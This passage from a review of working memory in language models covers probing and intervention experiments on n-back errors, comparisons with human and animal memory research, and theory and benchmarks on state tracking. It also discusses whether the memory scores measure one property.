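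Gong's summary is that models find the target but misread it. This describes the misses but not the false alarms on lures, which the two accounts were meant to explain. On those trials, attention usually landed on the lure. The precision account predicts this, but the reason seems to differ from the one it gives. The heads apparently attend to earlier copies of the current letter, and on a lure trial the copy is in the wrong position.

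Such a search also makes the result for misses less impressive. On every match trial, the target is a copy of the current letter, so a head that searches for copies will attend to it even if the head ignores distance. The low figure for correctly reported non-matches fits this reading, since the target then holds a different letter. A model that attends this way could still do n-back if it encoded how far back the copy was and used that distance in its answer.

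### Information that is present but not used

To test whether models represent the distance between the current letter and its earlier copy, Gong trained a logistic regression probe on the residual stream at the current letter. Gong used only trials in which that letter had an earlier copy, and trained the probe to distinguish copies at the target position from copies at a lure position. Gong fitted a separate probe at each of nine depths in the network and tested it on sequences not used in training.

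The measure of success was the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a random match gets a higher score than a random lure. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. For the model itself, the score was how strongly it preferred "match" over "no match".

| Models and test | Model's own preference | Probe at its best depth |
|---|---|---|
| median of 15 models, 2-back | 0.63 | 1.00 |
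| median of 15 models, 3-back | 0.58 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, 2-back | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, 3-back | 0.64 | 0.997 |

The probes also worked on trials that the models got wrong, typically identifying 95% of the lures that a model had labeled as matches at 2-back and 86% at 3-back. The probe was at chance on the input to the first layer, which contains only the current letter, so the model's layers must have computed the distance. The information was clearest in the middle layers and faded toward the output.

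The older GPT-2 models were a partial exception. At 3-back, the probe identified only 53% to 69% of their false alarms as lures, so some of their errors may come from missing information.

Being able to read information from a model's activations with a probe doesn't prove that later parts of the model use it. In the rhyming experiments, a probe could find the coming rhyme in several models whose choice of word didn't depend on that information. A model may therefore fail an n-back trial even when its activations contain the information needed to answer.

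Psychologists similarly distinguish available memories, which are still stored, from accessible ones, which a person can retrieve. Guo and colleagues apply this distinction to models that give outdated values even though the current value is in the prompt. The gap between availability and accessibility is wider in n-back, because the model retains the two letters and also computes how far apart they are, yet its answer barely reflects that distance.

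### Removing the other letters

Gong then changed the models' activations to see which changes improved their answers. Dividing a head's attention scores by a number below 1 before the softmax sharpens its attention. In the earlier example, where a head gives the right letter 79% of the weight, dividing by 0.67 raises that share to 91%.

Gong tested the interference account with a more elaborate change. Gong averaged the activations for each of the 20 letters in the test and found the 19 directions in which these averages differ. A vector's component along these directions indicates its letter. For each new letter, Gong halved this component in the vectors of all earlier letters except the target, at every layer. The model still had information about where each item was, but less about which letter it had been.

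Gong applied the main changes to all 15 models at 2-back, 3-back and 4-back, but left out two of the 45 combinations because the unmodified model scored close to chance.

| Change to the model | Median change in d' |
|---|---|
| half of the letter information removed from non-targets | +0.60 |
| all of the letter information removed from non-targets | +0.46 |
| half of the component along 19 random directions removed | −0.03 |
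| letter information removed from the target instead | −1.54 |
| sharper attention in the three main heads | +0.05 |
| flatter attention in the three main heads | −0.32 |
| ten main heads disabled | −0.93 |
| ten random heads from the same layers disabled | 0.00 |

Halving the letter information of non-targets improved 42 of the 43 combinations. At 2-back and 3-back, it lowered the median false-alarm rate from 23% to 9%, while the hit rate rose only from 81% to 83%. Random directions had no such effect, so the improvement didn't come from just weakening the activations. Gong also changed the sharpness of attention in every head at once. Slightly flatter attention was best in 19 of 30 cases, and sharper attention in only two.

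A simple equation shows why removing the other letters can help so much:

d' = (S + β) / √(D + Z)

S is the distance that the correct signal alone would put between matches and non-matches. β is the change in that distance due to the other letters, and it is negative when lures push non-matches toward "match". D is the variance in the decision due to the other letters, and Z is the variance from everything else. With S = 2, β = −1, D = 1 and Z = 1, d' is 0.71. Halving the other letters' contribution halves β and cuts D to a quarter of its value, so d' rises to 1.34. Sharpening a few heads removes only the unwanted content that those heads bring in, and they bring in little if they already attend mostly to the target.

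In the same example, removing the other letters completely would raise d' to 2. But the real models did better when Gong removed half of the information rather than all of it. Gong acknowledges that the equation doesn't explain this.

#### Why the comparison isn't quite fair

The experiment is strong evidence that the other letters affect the decision, but it is less useful for choosing between the two accounts. To remove the other letters, Gong had to specify which letter was the target, which a model has to work out for itself in n-back. Sharpening attention doesn't give the model this information. A fairer comparison would use the same knowledge to force the main heads to attend to the target.

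The improvement also doesn't rule out that the models were doing the easier task of reporting any recent repeat as a match. Once the other letters are blurred, the target is the only recent letter that can still match clearly, so a model doing the easier task would answer mostly correctly without changing its rule.

Gong's probes show that the models represent the distance, but a model might do that for other purposes and not use it in the n-back task. A better test would strengthen the distance information just before the decision and leave the letters unchanged. If false alarms on lures then fell sharply, that would mean the model had been using the distance information, but it was too weak to prevent the errors. If nothing changed, the model probably wasn't following the n-back rule.

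### Larger models

The largest model in the study, Qwen2.5-14B, benefited more than most from having the other letters' information halved.

| Test | d' of the unmodified model | d' with half of the letter information removed from non-targets |
|---|---|---|
| 2-back | 2.42 | 2.88 |
| 3-back | 1.60 | 3.38 |
| 4-back | 1.29 | 2.05 |

After the change, the model did better at 3-back than at 2-back, so the remaining errors don't simply increase with n. The larger of the 15 models tended to gain more from the change. Xiong and colleagues had instead found that a narrower version, which removed a single direction, helped the weakest models most. When Gong repeated their version, it raised d' by a median of only 0.11.

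The evidence from attention heads is weaker in Qwen2.5-14B. Its main heads attended elsewhere on 68% of misses at 2-back and 51% at 3-back, compared with medians of 16% and 7%. Disabling the ten main heads lowered d' by about 1.6 in the smallest Pythia models but by only 0.21 in Qwen2.5-14B. Qwen2.5-14B seems to spread the task over many heads, so the five that Gong followed may not show where the model attends.

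Qwen2.5-14B is small and old compared with current models. GPT-5.4 usually answered correctly up to 3-back, so researchers would need a harder version of the task to find enough errors to study. *Backward Digit Span Benchmarks Working Memory in LLMs* infers interference in frontier models only from their answers. Interference may well persist in these models, but letter n-back experiments on small models can't show that it does.

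### A capacity or a habit

A two-layer transformer can learn n-back almost perfectly, but pretrained models with up to 48 layers do poorly at 6-back. The transformer architecture alone therefore can't explain their poor performance. Training on text must have left them with a way of comparing letters that works badly for this task.

Detecting that a name or phrase appeared recently often helps a model predict the next word, but whether it appeared exactly three tokens ago rarely matters. A model could therefore learn to respond strongly to recent repeats and give little weight to their exact distance. This would produce false alarms on lures. Its scores might also fall as n grows, because at 6-back a lure five places back is more recent than the target.

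The small transformers, however, had to learn only one task with 20 letters. A language model needs the same vectors for grammar, facts and everything else in the text, so it may not separate recent items as cleanly. Chattaraj and Raj similarly suggest that larger models do better at recalling first values in their tests because they have more room for separate representations. But a simple shortage of room does not easily explain Gong's results, because the other letters should then interfere less in larger models, and removing them should help those models less.

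Gong also trained recurrent networks, which can't look back at earlier letters and must compress everything they read into a state of fixed size. That state is closer to a memory store in the ordinary sense. The results suggest that how a network uses its state can matter as much as the state's size. A standard type, the LSTM, solved every n with a state of 512 numbers, but with 32 numbers its d' fell from 8.2 at 1-back to 1.8 at 6-back. Another type, the LRU, barely declined with 32 numbers, while a selective state-space model's d' fell from 8.2 to 2.9 even with 512.

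A limit that training could remove still affects anyone using the model as it is. Training also changes human scores, as it did for Sidney Smith with binary digits. Psychologists ask whether his improvement carries over to material for which he has no such trick, rather than concluding that he had no memory limit to begin with.

Researchers could also test this in a language model by training it further on n-back and then testing it on backward digit span or on streams of changing values. If only n-back improved, the original limit was probably a habit specific to that task. If the other scores rose too, the model would have learned something more general about separating relevant items from irrelevant ones. Xiong and colleagues found that models with better working memory scores also do better on standard benchmarks, but that correlation doesn't show whether n-back training transfers to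 other tasks, because better-trained models tend to be better at most things.

### Whether people make these errors for the same reason

Both Gong and Xiong and colleagues see a resemblance to interference theories of human working memory. However, most evidence for those theories comes from people's answers and response times, and other mechanisms can produce the same errors. Guo and colleagues are more cautious, describing the parallel between their results and human memory as a computational analogy rather than a shared biological mechanism.

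Beukers, Hamin and colleagues (2023), in *When Working Memory May Be Just Working, Not Memory*, built a neural network that reproduces human n-back errors even though its working memory retains nothing from one letter to the next. The network saves every letter in a separate long-term store with no size limit, along with a tag, a list of numbers that drifts randomly during the test. When a new letter appears, the network retrieves similar memories and uses their tags to estimate how long ago each one was stored. The further back two neighbouring letters are, the harder their tags are to tell apart.

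The network did worse at 3-back than at 2-back and reported lures as matches, as people did in a 2007 study by Michael Kane and colleagues. But when a matching sequence also contained a lure, the network reported more matches than usual, whereas people at 3-back reported fewer.

This network is in some ways closer to a transformer than to the usual picture of human working memory, because it keeps every letter and retrieves them by similarity. But its lure errors arise because its information about distance is poor, while most of the models Gong tested had excellent information about distance and hardly used it. Two systems can therefore show the same decline and make the same lure errors for different reasons. It isn't clear which of the two people resemble more, since nobody can train a comparable probe on a person doing n-back.

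Some human experiments on other tasks favour an explanation closer to the precision account. In one, reported in *Swap errors in visual working memory are fully explained by cue-feature variability* (McMaster, Tomić and colleagues, 2022), ten people saw six ellipses at different places and angles. A second later they saw a line at one of the angles and had to indicate where that ellipse had been. They chose the place of another ellipse more often when the ellipses were nearly round, which made the angles hard to remember. A separate measure of how imprecisely people remembered the angles predicted how often they made this mistake.

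On this explanation, people kept the link between each ellipse's angle and place, but selected the wrong ellipse because they were unsure of the angles. A memory model built on this idea also fitted the answers better than two versions of an interference model. The experiment used shapes rather than letters, so it doesn't establish how people make lure errors in n-back, but it shows that not all the human evidence favours interference.

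Brain scans also haven't settled whether a person who falls for a lure has retrieved the wrong letter or misused the right one, because they show only which parts of the brain are active. In *N-back task revisited*, Hidalgo-Lopez, Noachtar and Pletzer (2025) scanned 159 women during n-back and found that the middle frontal gyrus and the caudate responded more strongly to matches than to lures.

Recordings from individual neurons come closer to what Gong could do with transformers. *The neural basis of swap errors in working memory* (Alleman, Panichello and colleagues, 2024) analysed recordings from two monkeys that had to remember two colours, one shown above the other. After a delay, a cue indicated which colour to report. One monkey reported the wrong colour in roughly 8% to 19% of trials and the other in 4% to 8%.

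The researchers found no consistent evidence that the monkeys had stored the colours in the wrong places or misread the cue. The error appeared when the monkey selected a colour from memory, when neural activity represented the wrong colour as the requested one. This resembles a model that encodes a lure's position but still responds to it as the target. But the monkeys had to remember only two items and were told which one to report, whereas in n-back the relevant item changes with every letter. Similar recordings during n-back would be a much better test of whether brains and transformers make these errors in the same way.

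## How many changes a transformer can follow: theory and trained networks

State tracking means keeping track of something's current condition through a series of changes. Unlike n-back and digit span, which came to language models from psychology, this measure comes from the design of the transformer itself. The architecture doesn't set the limit on n-back, but it very probably does for some kinds of state tracking, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers and can take only a limited number of consecutive steps before it has to answer.

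### Five cups and a list of swaps

Five cups, A to E, stand in positions 1 to 5, and someone reads out a list of swaps.

| Swap | Order afterward |
|---|---|
| none yet | A B C D E |
| positions 1 and 3 | C B A D E |
| positions 3 and 5 | C B E D A |
| positions 2 and 4 | C D E B A |
| positions 1 and 2 | D C E B A |

The list gives only positions, not cups, so no single line shows where A ended up. Finding A requires knowing where it was before each swap. In the key-value streams, by contrast, the last line about "visual art" contained the answer.

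A permutation is a rearrangement of a fixed set of objects. Each swap is a permutation, and so is any sequence of swaps. The first two swaps together move the cup in position 1 to position 5, the one in 5 to 3, and the one in 3 to 1. The last two move the cup in 1 to 2, the one in 2 to 4, and the one in 4 to 1. Composing permutations means applying them one after another, so following the cups means composing the whole list of swaps. The order matters, since doing the first two swaps in the opposite order gives E B A D C instead of C B E D A.

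A longer list of swaps takes more steps to follow but no more storage. Five cups have 120 possible orders, so recording the current one takes about 7 bits, whether the list has four swaps or four million.

Some of the steps can happen at the same time. One person can combine the first two swaps while another combines the next two, since neither needs to know where the cups started. They then combine their results. With enough people, eight swaps take three rounds, 1,024 swaps take ten, and a million take 20. The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the list's length, because each round halves the number of results left to combine.

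### Why a fixed number of layers may not be enough

*A First-Principles Theory of Slow Thinking and Active Perception* (2026) represents a transformer's computation as a graph. As the text grows, the graph gets larger, but its longest chain of steps stays proportional to the number of layers. A model with 48 layers that spent one layer on each swap could follow only 48 swaps. It could follow many more by combining swaps in pairs, but the number of rounds needed would still grow with the number of swaps, while the number of layers is fixed.

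Simpler puzzles have shortcuts. Whether a light is on depends only on whether someone has flipped the switch an odd or even number of times, and a network can count flips in a fixed number of layers. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) describes a similar shortcut for three objects, which needs only two counts. Most researchers believe that no such shortcut exists for five objects.

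Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, explain the formal basis for this belief, which involves two classes of problems:

- TC0 contains the problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve. The circuits may get wider as the input grows, though not explosively, and they may use gates that check whether at least a certain number of their inputs are on.
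- NC1 contains the problems that circuits of simple gates can solve if their depth grows with the logarithm of the input length. Combining swaps in pairs is a computation of this kind.

In 1989, David Barrington proved that every problem in NC1 can be turned into one about tracking five objects, so tracking five objects is as hard as anything in that class. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that transformers can solve only problems in TC0 if the precision of their numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the text length. If such a transformer with a fixed number of layers could track five objects through any number of changes, TC0 and NC1 would therefore be the same class.

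They are widely conjectured to differ, and *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) still treated this as an assumption in November 2026. Wide belief in a conjecture is now weaker evidence that it is true. That same month, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) reported in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic and OpenAI had proved VP ≠ VNP, a central conjecture about the difficulty of computation, and had recently refuted another, the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

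The result also concerns lists of every length, and for any particular length, some transformer is deep enough. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) points out that such a bound doesn't show why a model makes mistakes on a finite list.

### How many layers trained networks need

Merrill and colleagues therefore trained networks on three tasks with 60 possible states each. The first used the arrangements of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce, which are as hard to track as all 120 arrangements. In the second, the order of the changes also mattered, but a fixed-depth circuit can solve it. The third was addition on a clock with 60 hours. The networks had to give the state after every step, and the researchers looked for the smallest number of layers that reached 90% accuracy at each sequence length.

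On both puzzles in which order matters, transformers needed more layers for longer sequences. So did two state-space models, S4 and Mamba. Although these models carry a running state from token to token, each update is simple enough for a fixed-depth circuit to calculate the whole series at once, and Merrill and colleagues proved that the models are confined to TC0 too.

A simple recurrent network needed only one layer for all three puzzles, at every length. It computes each state from the previous one with a nonlinear step, so its chain of steps grows with the text. But this chain is hard to compute in parallel, and parallel computation makes large models practical to train. A modified state-space model, in which each input could change the state more freely, also needed only one layer and is easier to parallelise.

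The theory predicts the growing number of layers on the five-object puzzle. The result on the other puzzle is harder to explain, because no known theorem rules out a fixed-depth circuit that solves it. Merrill and colleagues suggested that transformers might be unable to represent the solution, or that training might fail to find it.

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* makes the first explanation less likely. It proves that an idealised transformer, whose attention heads average over the best-matching positions and ignore the rest, can solve every puzzle of this easier kind. However, the construction in the proof would need 32 layers for Merrill's puzzle, so a shallower network would need a solution that uses fewer layers.

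### Two methods that trained transformers learn

Li and colleagues studied how successful models track changes. They fine-tuned language models, mostly the small pretrained model Pythia-160M, on sequences of 100 rearrangements of three or five objects. The models had to give the order of the objects after each rearrangement.

Each model learned one of two methods. Some combined neighbouring rearrangements in pairs, as the helpers did with the cups, which takes only seven rounds for 100 rearrangements. Others first computed the parity of the final order (whether an even or odd number of swaps would produce it), which rules out half of the possible orders. They then found the right order among the rest in a way that resembled pairing.

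The main evidence came from activation patching. Li and colleagues changed the first rearrangement in a sequence, which changed the final order. They then restored the original activations for the beginning of the sequence at one layer and checked whether the original answer came back. If a model works step by step, the number of positions they have to restore should grow by one per layer. If it combines pairs, that number should roughly double with each layer, because each layer moves information about the first rearrangement twice as far. They found the doubling pattern and no sign of step-by-step tracking.

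Other tests distinguished the two methods.

| Test | Models that combine pairs | Models that find parity first |
|---|---|---|
| Probe for parity | fails, or works only at the last layer | works from early layers |
| Attention heads | tree-like pattern in later layers | some early heads attend to odd rearrangements |
| Progress in training | parity and full order improve together | parity first, full order later |
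| Longer sequences | parity and full order fail at the same length | full order fails earlier than parity |

Models that combined pairs usually did better on longer sequences than models that used the parity method, but both were accurate only up to about the length they had trained on. Changing only the order of the training data could change which method a model learned. Training a model to predict parity first also made it more likely to learn the parity method.

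Li and colleagues caution that other mechanisms could produce the same evidence. They trained the models specifically on permutations, so the experiments don't show that a language model combines changes in pairs when it reads a story or a program.

### When depth is not the obstacle

Training often fails to find a solution even when the architecture allows one. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, trained small transformers, most with four layers, on sequences of 100 steps. After the first few steps, the models could no longer identify the exact state, but they could often still identify which group of states it belonged to.

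In one puzzle with 12 states in three groups of four, a model named the right group 99.96% of the time but the right state only 24.98% of the time, as expected from guessing among the group's four states. In a puzzle with four objects, whose 24 possible arrangements split into two parity groups of 12, models that had the right group picked the right arrangement about 8.3% of the time, or one in twelve. Changing the order of the earlier steps barely affected the predictions, so the models were apparently counting the steps and ignoring their order.

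A fixed-depth circuit can solve both puzzles, but after five million training updates on the four-object puzzle, the models tracked the objects accurately for only nine steps. On the 60 even arrangements of five objects, which don't divide into groups that counting could reveal, the models did no better than chance after the first few steps.

These models retained a fact about the entire sequence but lost everything that depended on order. A model with a small store would lose different information, and might remember only the recent swaps, although both failures look like lapses of memory.

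Letting the depth grow with the input doesn't guarantee success either. *The Lagrangian Brain* (2026) tests a looped transformer, which runs the same layers repeatedly, once for every eight steps in the sequence, along with two ordinary transformers. None of the three got more than 14.4% of five-object, 40-step sequences exactly right, even though they had trained on sequences of that length. The theorem about fixed depth can't explain the looped model's failure, but better training might have improved the model, which served as a comparison for a rival method.

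Training data may be part of the problem. *A Held-Out Transition-Pair Falsifier for Long-Horizon Non-Abelian State Tracking* (2026) describes experiments by Shakerinava and colleagues in which transformers needed much more data as sequences got longer and the number of states grew. Training at one sequence length hardly helped the models at another.

### Swaps, boxes and program variables

Many changes described in text are easier to follow than shuffled cups. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* introduces StateBench, a benchmark that sorts changes into four levels according to how a program might alter its variables. The researchers trained transformers of 275 million parameters on sequences of 8 to 256 changes and tested them on up to 64,000. They also tested Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, and GPT-6 Sol and Luna without training them on the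 task.

| Kind of change | Example | Transformers trained on the task | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| set once | let x = 4 | unreliable beyond training lengths | strong |
| overwrite with a new value | x = 4, later x = 2 | unreliable beyond training lengths | strong |
| change based on the variable's own value | x = x + 5 | unreliable beyond training lengths | at chance by 10,000 to 64,000 tokens |
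| copy or swap between variables | x = y | not fully learned even at training lengths | at chance by 10,000 to 64,000 tokens |

The streams of changing values in the interference experiments belong to the second level. A single idealised attention head can solve such a problem by finding the most recent assignment, regardless of how many came before. Models that give outdated values for a key therefore have trouble with retrieval, not a shortage of serial steps, and the two kinds of failure need separate tests.

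In some of these results, models also do better than the theory predicts. Real transformers store numbers with fixed precision. Under one standard account of their arithmetic, such a transformer can handle inputs of every length only if each variable is set once. Yet frontier models handled overwritten values well at the lengths tested.

An architecture can also be powerful enough in theory but fail in practice. Olmo-3-Hybrid combines attention with recurrent layers that can, in principle, track any system with finitely many states. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) cites transformers' limits at state tracking as one reason for such designs. After ordinary pretraining, the 7-billion-parameter hybrid scored at chance on StateBench's hardest level at every length, as did the ordinary transformer. Smaller hybrids trained directly on that level learned it and could handle sequences somewhat longer than those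 they had trained on.

Earlier studies of entity tracking had more favourable results. In these tests, a model might read that an apple is in box A and that someone moves the contents of A to box B, and then has to say what a box contains. *Chain and Causal Attention for Efficient Entity Tracking* (Fagnou, Caillon and colleagues, 2024) reviews this work. In 2021, researchers could read the contents of beakers in a story from the activations of two language models, T5 and BART. In 2023, Najoung Kim and Sebastian Schuster found that, among the models they tested without further training, only those trained on code as well as text could track entities reliably.

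How much such a result shows depends on how the story is worded. Merrill and colleagues point out that Kim and Schuster's format isn't the hard kind, but a story in which five people keep trading coins is. If each sentence names an object and its new place, a model only needs to find the last sentence about that object. A model that does well on such stories may still fail on stories about trades.

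How often the hard kind occurs in practice is uncertain. The StateBench paper measured, for short Python programs from another benchmark, at how many steps changing a variable's value could affect the output. Many programs had hardly any such steps, but in many others nearly every step was one, as in StateBench's two harder levels. Within the hardest level, the trained models also did worse on sequences in which more steps mattered.

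### How much information can pass between parts of a text

A single pass may also have a limit that has little to do with the number of steps. *Lost in Transmission* (Schnabel, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2025) suggests that models can accurately move only a small amount of information from earlier parts of a text to later ones. Its mathematical model splits the text in two at an arbitrary point. Computation on the second part can draw on the first only through a summary with a fixed number of bits and a fixed number of individual tokens. The summary cannot depend on what comes after the split.

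Schnabel and colleagues class a problem as easy if a small, constant allowance is enough at every text length. Looking up one item takes one token. For the five cups, a summary of 7 bits is enough, because it can record the order after the first part of the list, and the second part gives the remaining changes. Deciding whether a string of ones and zeros contains more ones than zeros is hard, because the summary has to include a running count, so the number of bits it needs grows with the logarithm of the length.

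These two problems rank in the opposite order by the serial depth they require. A single gate of the kind allowed in TC0 can decide which digit is in the majority, while tracking the five cups probably takes more layers as the sequence gets longer. A model could therefore be good at one and bad at the other, and no single number would describe both abilities.

Schnabel and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini models on both classes of problem, at first without written reasoning. Most did well on the easy problems at all lengths, but no model did better than guessing on the hard ones at length 200. The same contrast appeared with hotel reviews, where models were much better at finding the one negative review in a collection than at deciding whether most reviews were positive.

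The pattern fits the theory, but the two tasks require similar amounts of information, which weakens the evidence. By the researchers' calculation, 8 bits are enough to find the majority among 200 digits, only one more than the five cups require. A bandwidth limit could explain the failure at 200 digits only if it were extremely tight, and trouble with counting would explain it just as well. Their mathematical model also puts no limit on the computation on each side of the cut, so it can't detect a shortage of serial steps. The researchers say they don't know what causes the limited bandwidth.

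### What changes when a model writes the state down

A model that writes the order of the cups after every swap no longer has to follow the whole list of swaps in one pass. After the first swap it writes "C B A D E". To handle the next one, it needs only that line and the words "positions 3 and 5". The model can carry out more consecutive steps by writing more. Because the work per swap stays the same, a model with a fixed number of layers can in principle continue indefinitely.

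Writing out intermediate steps also removes the limit on information flow. Schnabel and colleagues proved that, given enough written steps, 2 bits of summary and three looked-up tokens at a time suffice for any problem a computer can solve. In the proof, the model writes out the complete state of a simple computer after each of the computer's steps, so each new step depends on only a few earlier symbols. The number of tokens could be impractically large.

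*Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) proves that a model confined to TC0 stays there if the number of tokens it writes grows only with the logarithm of the input length. Suppose a model may write a ten-symbol note, using only 0s and 1s, about a list of 1,024 swaps. Only 1,024 different notes are possible, so a wide circuit could check all of them at once and find the one the model would have written. Extra width can therefore replace any depth the note saves. This method fails if the model writes the state after every swap, because there are far too many possible texts to check.

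In Schnabel and colleagues' tests, ordinary models improved only modestly on the hard problems when they could write about 250 words. The reasoning models o3 and, to a lesser extent, Gemini 2.5 Flash did very well with no length limit, sometimes using more than 10,000 tokens. Ordinary and reasoning models differed in a similar way on the mind-reading trick with four numbers.

These proofs assume that every step is correct. A model that updates the cups correctly 99.9% of the time would get through 1,000 swaps without a mistake only about 37% of the time, and one wrong line usually makes all the later ones wrong. The written orders also look alike, and the model must use the latest one, as in the tests of proactive interference. These problems may be why reasoning models can still fail on StateBench's long sequences, even though the bound on a single pass doesn't apply when they write out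 the steps.

### Where people and transformers run out

People and transformers struggle to track the cups for different reasons. The entries for people below are based on Cowan's estimate that working memory holds three to five chunks, not on an experiment with cups.

| What increases | Person without paper | Transformer in a single pass | Transformer that writes each state |
|---|---|---|---|
| swaps, with five cups | takes longer, with more chances to slip, but no more to hold | needs more consecutive steps, and its layers may run out | writes more text, with the same work per swap |
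| cups | soon has more to hold than memory allows | has more to pass along: 7 bits for five cups, 22 for ten | writes longer lines |
| digits, when looking for the majority | keeps one running tally | needs few consecutive steps, but a larger count to pass along | writes a tally |

A person follows each swap as it happens and starts the next one from the result, which is more like a simple recurrent network than a transformer. Someone who can track five cups through ten swaps has no fixed number of layers to stop them from tracking a thousand, though tiredness and mistakes would eventually make them lose track.

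Adding cups also makes the task harder for a transformer, and models get worse at recalling bindings as the number of bindings rises, even when none of them change. The number of swaps can't be converted into a number of items comparable to Cowan's three to five chunks, because a swap doesn't change how much has to be remembered.

A transformer also has no single maximum number of changes it can follow. If someone lifts the cups halfway through and announces where each one is, the earlier swaps no longer affect the answer. The theorem implies only that the model fails on some lists of swaps, and a list with such announcements may be easy at any length. So a model that has correctly followed a log of 10,000 entries may have needed to combine only the last few.

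## Whether the scores measure one property

The same model can repeat fifty digits, fail to reverse fifteen, and do about as well as a person at 3-back. Researchers report all three results as measurements of working memory. If that is right, the three tests should measure the same property, and psychologists have standard ways of checking whether they do.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property its users say it measures. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out the idea in 1955 for properties that nobody can observe directly, such as personality traits. Psychologists can't compare a score with the trait itself, so they compare it with other scores. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes the main checks. Tests of the same property should agree with each other (convergent validity) and agree less with tests of other properties (discriminant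 validity). Scores should also predict future performance (predictive validity). If n-back and backward span both measure working memory in language models, their scores should agree more closely with each other than with a vocabulary score, and both should predict how well the model reasons.

Researchers usually express agreement between two scores as a correlation, r, which is 1 if the scores rise together in a straight line and 0 if they have no linear relationship. Squaring r gives the share of variation the two scores have in common, so a correlation of 0.5 means they share 25% of their variation.

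Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks for language models. Only 53% of the papers offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it claimed to, and 35% compared it with other benchmarks for similar abilities. When comparing models, 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

However, agreement between scores isn't enough to show that they measure one property. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027), a review of psychological research on language models, adopts a stricter condition from the psychologist Denny Borsboom and colleagues. It requires that the property exist in whatever takes the test, and that differences in the property cause differences in the score. If weak models have trouble with a prompt format, scores on several memory tests that use it may agree closely without measuring memory.

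### What the tests have in common in people

In people, working memory is closely linked to fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. In Raven's matrices, a common test of fluid intelligence, the test-taker sees a grid of patterns with one missing and chooses the pattern that completes it.

Single tests of the two abilities correlate at about 0.48 on average. Because single tests are noisy, psychologists also give several tests of each ability and estimate the correlation between what each set has in common, called a latent correlation. Burgoyne, Frank and Macnamara (2025), in *Complex span and the n-back lack convergent validity*, cite latent correlations from 0.53 to 0.85. The link is therefore strong, but most psychologists no longer regard the two abilities as identical.

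People's scores on one kind of working memory test only partly predict their scores on another. Burgoyne, Frank and Macnamara (2024), in *Which "working memory" are we talking about?*, gave 1,272 people two 3-back tests and three complex span tests, the family that includes reading span and operation span. The average correlation between the two kinds of test was 0.25. The latent correlation was 0.45, so the two kinds shared 20% of their reliable variation.

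N-back and complex span each correlated more strongly with fluid intelligence than with each other. Their latent correlations with fluid intelligence were 0.74 for n-back and 0.66 for complex span. Together they explained 68% of the variation in fluid intelligence. Of this, 30 percentage points were common to both, 24 came from n-back alone and 14 from complex span alone.

Burgoyne and colleagues describe earlier studies with similar results. Kane, Conway and colleagues (2007), in *Working Memory, Attention Control, and the N-Back Task*, tested 129 students and found no correlation above 0.22 between n-back and operation span. In 2013, Thomas Redick and Dakota Lindsey combined 20 studies with 2,178 people and found an average correlation of 0.20, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.24.

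In 2009, Florian Schmiedek and colleagues reported a very different result, a latent correlation of 0.96 between complex span and a set of updating tests that included n-back. They had only 96 participants, and one of the three span tests largely determined the result. In 2025, Oliver Wilhelm, Schmiedek and another colleague reanalysed the data from the 1,272 people and argued that a single working memory factor fits them well. Their model allows the two n-back tests to share variance beyond that factor, which they attribute to the test procedure. Burgoyne and colleagues reply that Wilhelm's team chose such allowances after looking at the data, and that further improvements of the same kind would bring back two clusters.

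Researchers disagree about whether the part that n-back doesn't share with span is an ability or a quirk of the procedure. Burgoyne and colleagues think it is the ability to let go of outdated information. Remembering three letters is easy for most people, but in 3-back they have to keep replacing them. In a 2016 study, people with lower fluid intelligence were more likely to mistake lures for matches, especially when the lure repeated a letter from far back, such as six places earlier in a 3-back test.

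Whichever side is right, single tests correlate only weakly in people. This matters for judging language models because most researchers give models only one test of each kind. If n-back and span scores correlated at 0.2 across models, the correlation would be no weaker than it is in people. The human correlations describe how people differ from one another rather than how well they do on average. Even if all models did better than people on span and worse on n-back, the two scores could still be highly correlated across models.

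### Correlations across models

Xiong and colleagues found that models' working memory scores correlate with their scores on standard benchmarks, and they liken this to the link between working memory and general intelligence in people. *Backward Digit Span Benchmarks Working Memory in LLMs* reports that backward span correlated significantly with two measures of fluid intelligence, Raven's matrices and ARC-AGI-1, in 15 frontier models. ARC-AGI-1 is a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples of coloured grids.

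These results are what one would expect if the tests measured working memory, but many other explanations remain possible. With 15 models, an ordinary correlation has to reach about 0.51 to be significant at the 5% level. The 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.51 runs from about 0 to 0.81, so a result that barely passes the threshold could reflect a negligible link or a very strong one.

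De Langis and colleagues reached a more negative conclusion after comparing their six models' memory scores with scores on two tests of other mental control abilities. They found no link like the one seen in people. In another version of their abstract, they also say there is no link with problem-solving benchmarks, contrary to Xiong and colleagues' finding, but the abstract printed with the paper omits this claim.

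One of the tests was the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. The model sorts cards by the number, shape or colour of their symbols without knowing which rule applies. It is told only whether each answer was right, and the rule changes without warning after 10 to 15 cards. Healthy adults are right about 77% of the time. With instructions adapted from the human test, five of the six models were right 30% to 32% of the time, and the sixth was right 12% of the time. Choosing one of the three rules at random would be right about 33% of the time.

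When almost every model scores near chance on a test, the scores can't show whether that test is related to anything else. The correlation also varies with the prompt. Calculated from the published scores, the correlation between card sorting and accuracy at reversing 15 digits is 0.32 with the basic prompt, 0.74 when the prompt explains a strategy, and 0.32 when it also adds headings. With six models, none of these figures differs reliably from zero or from the others.

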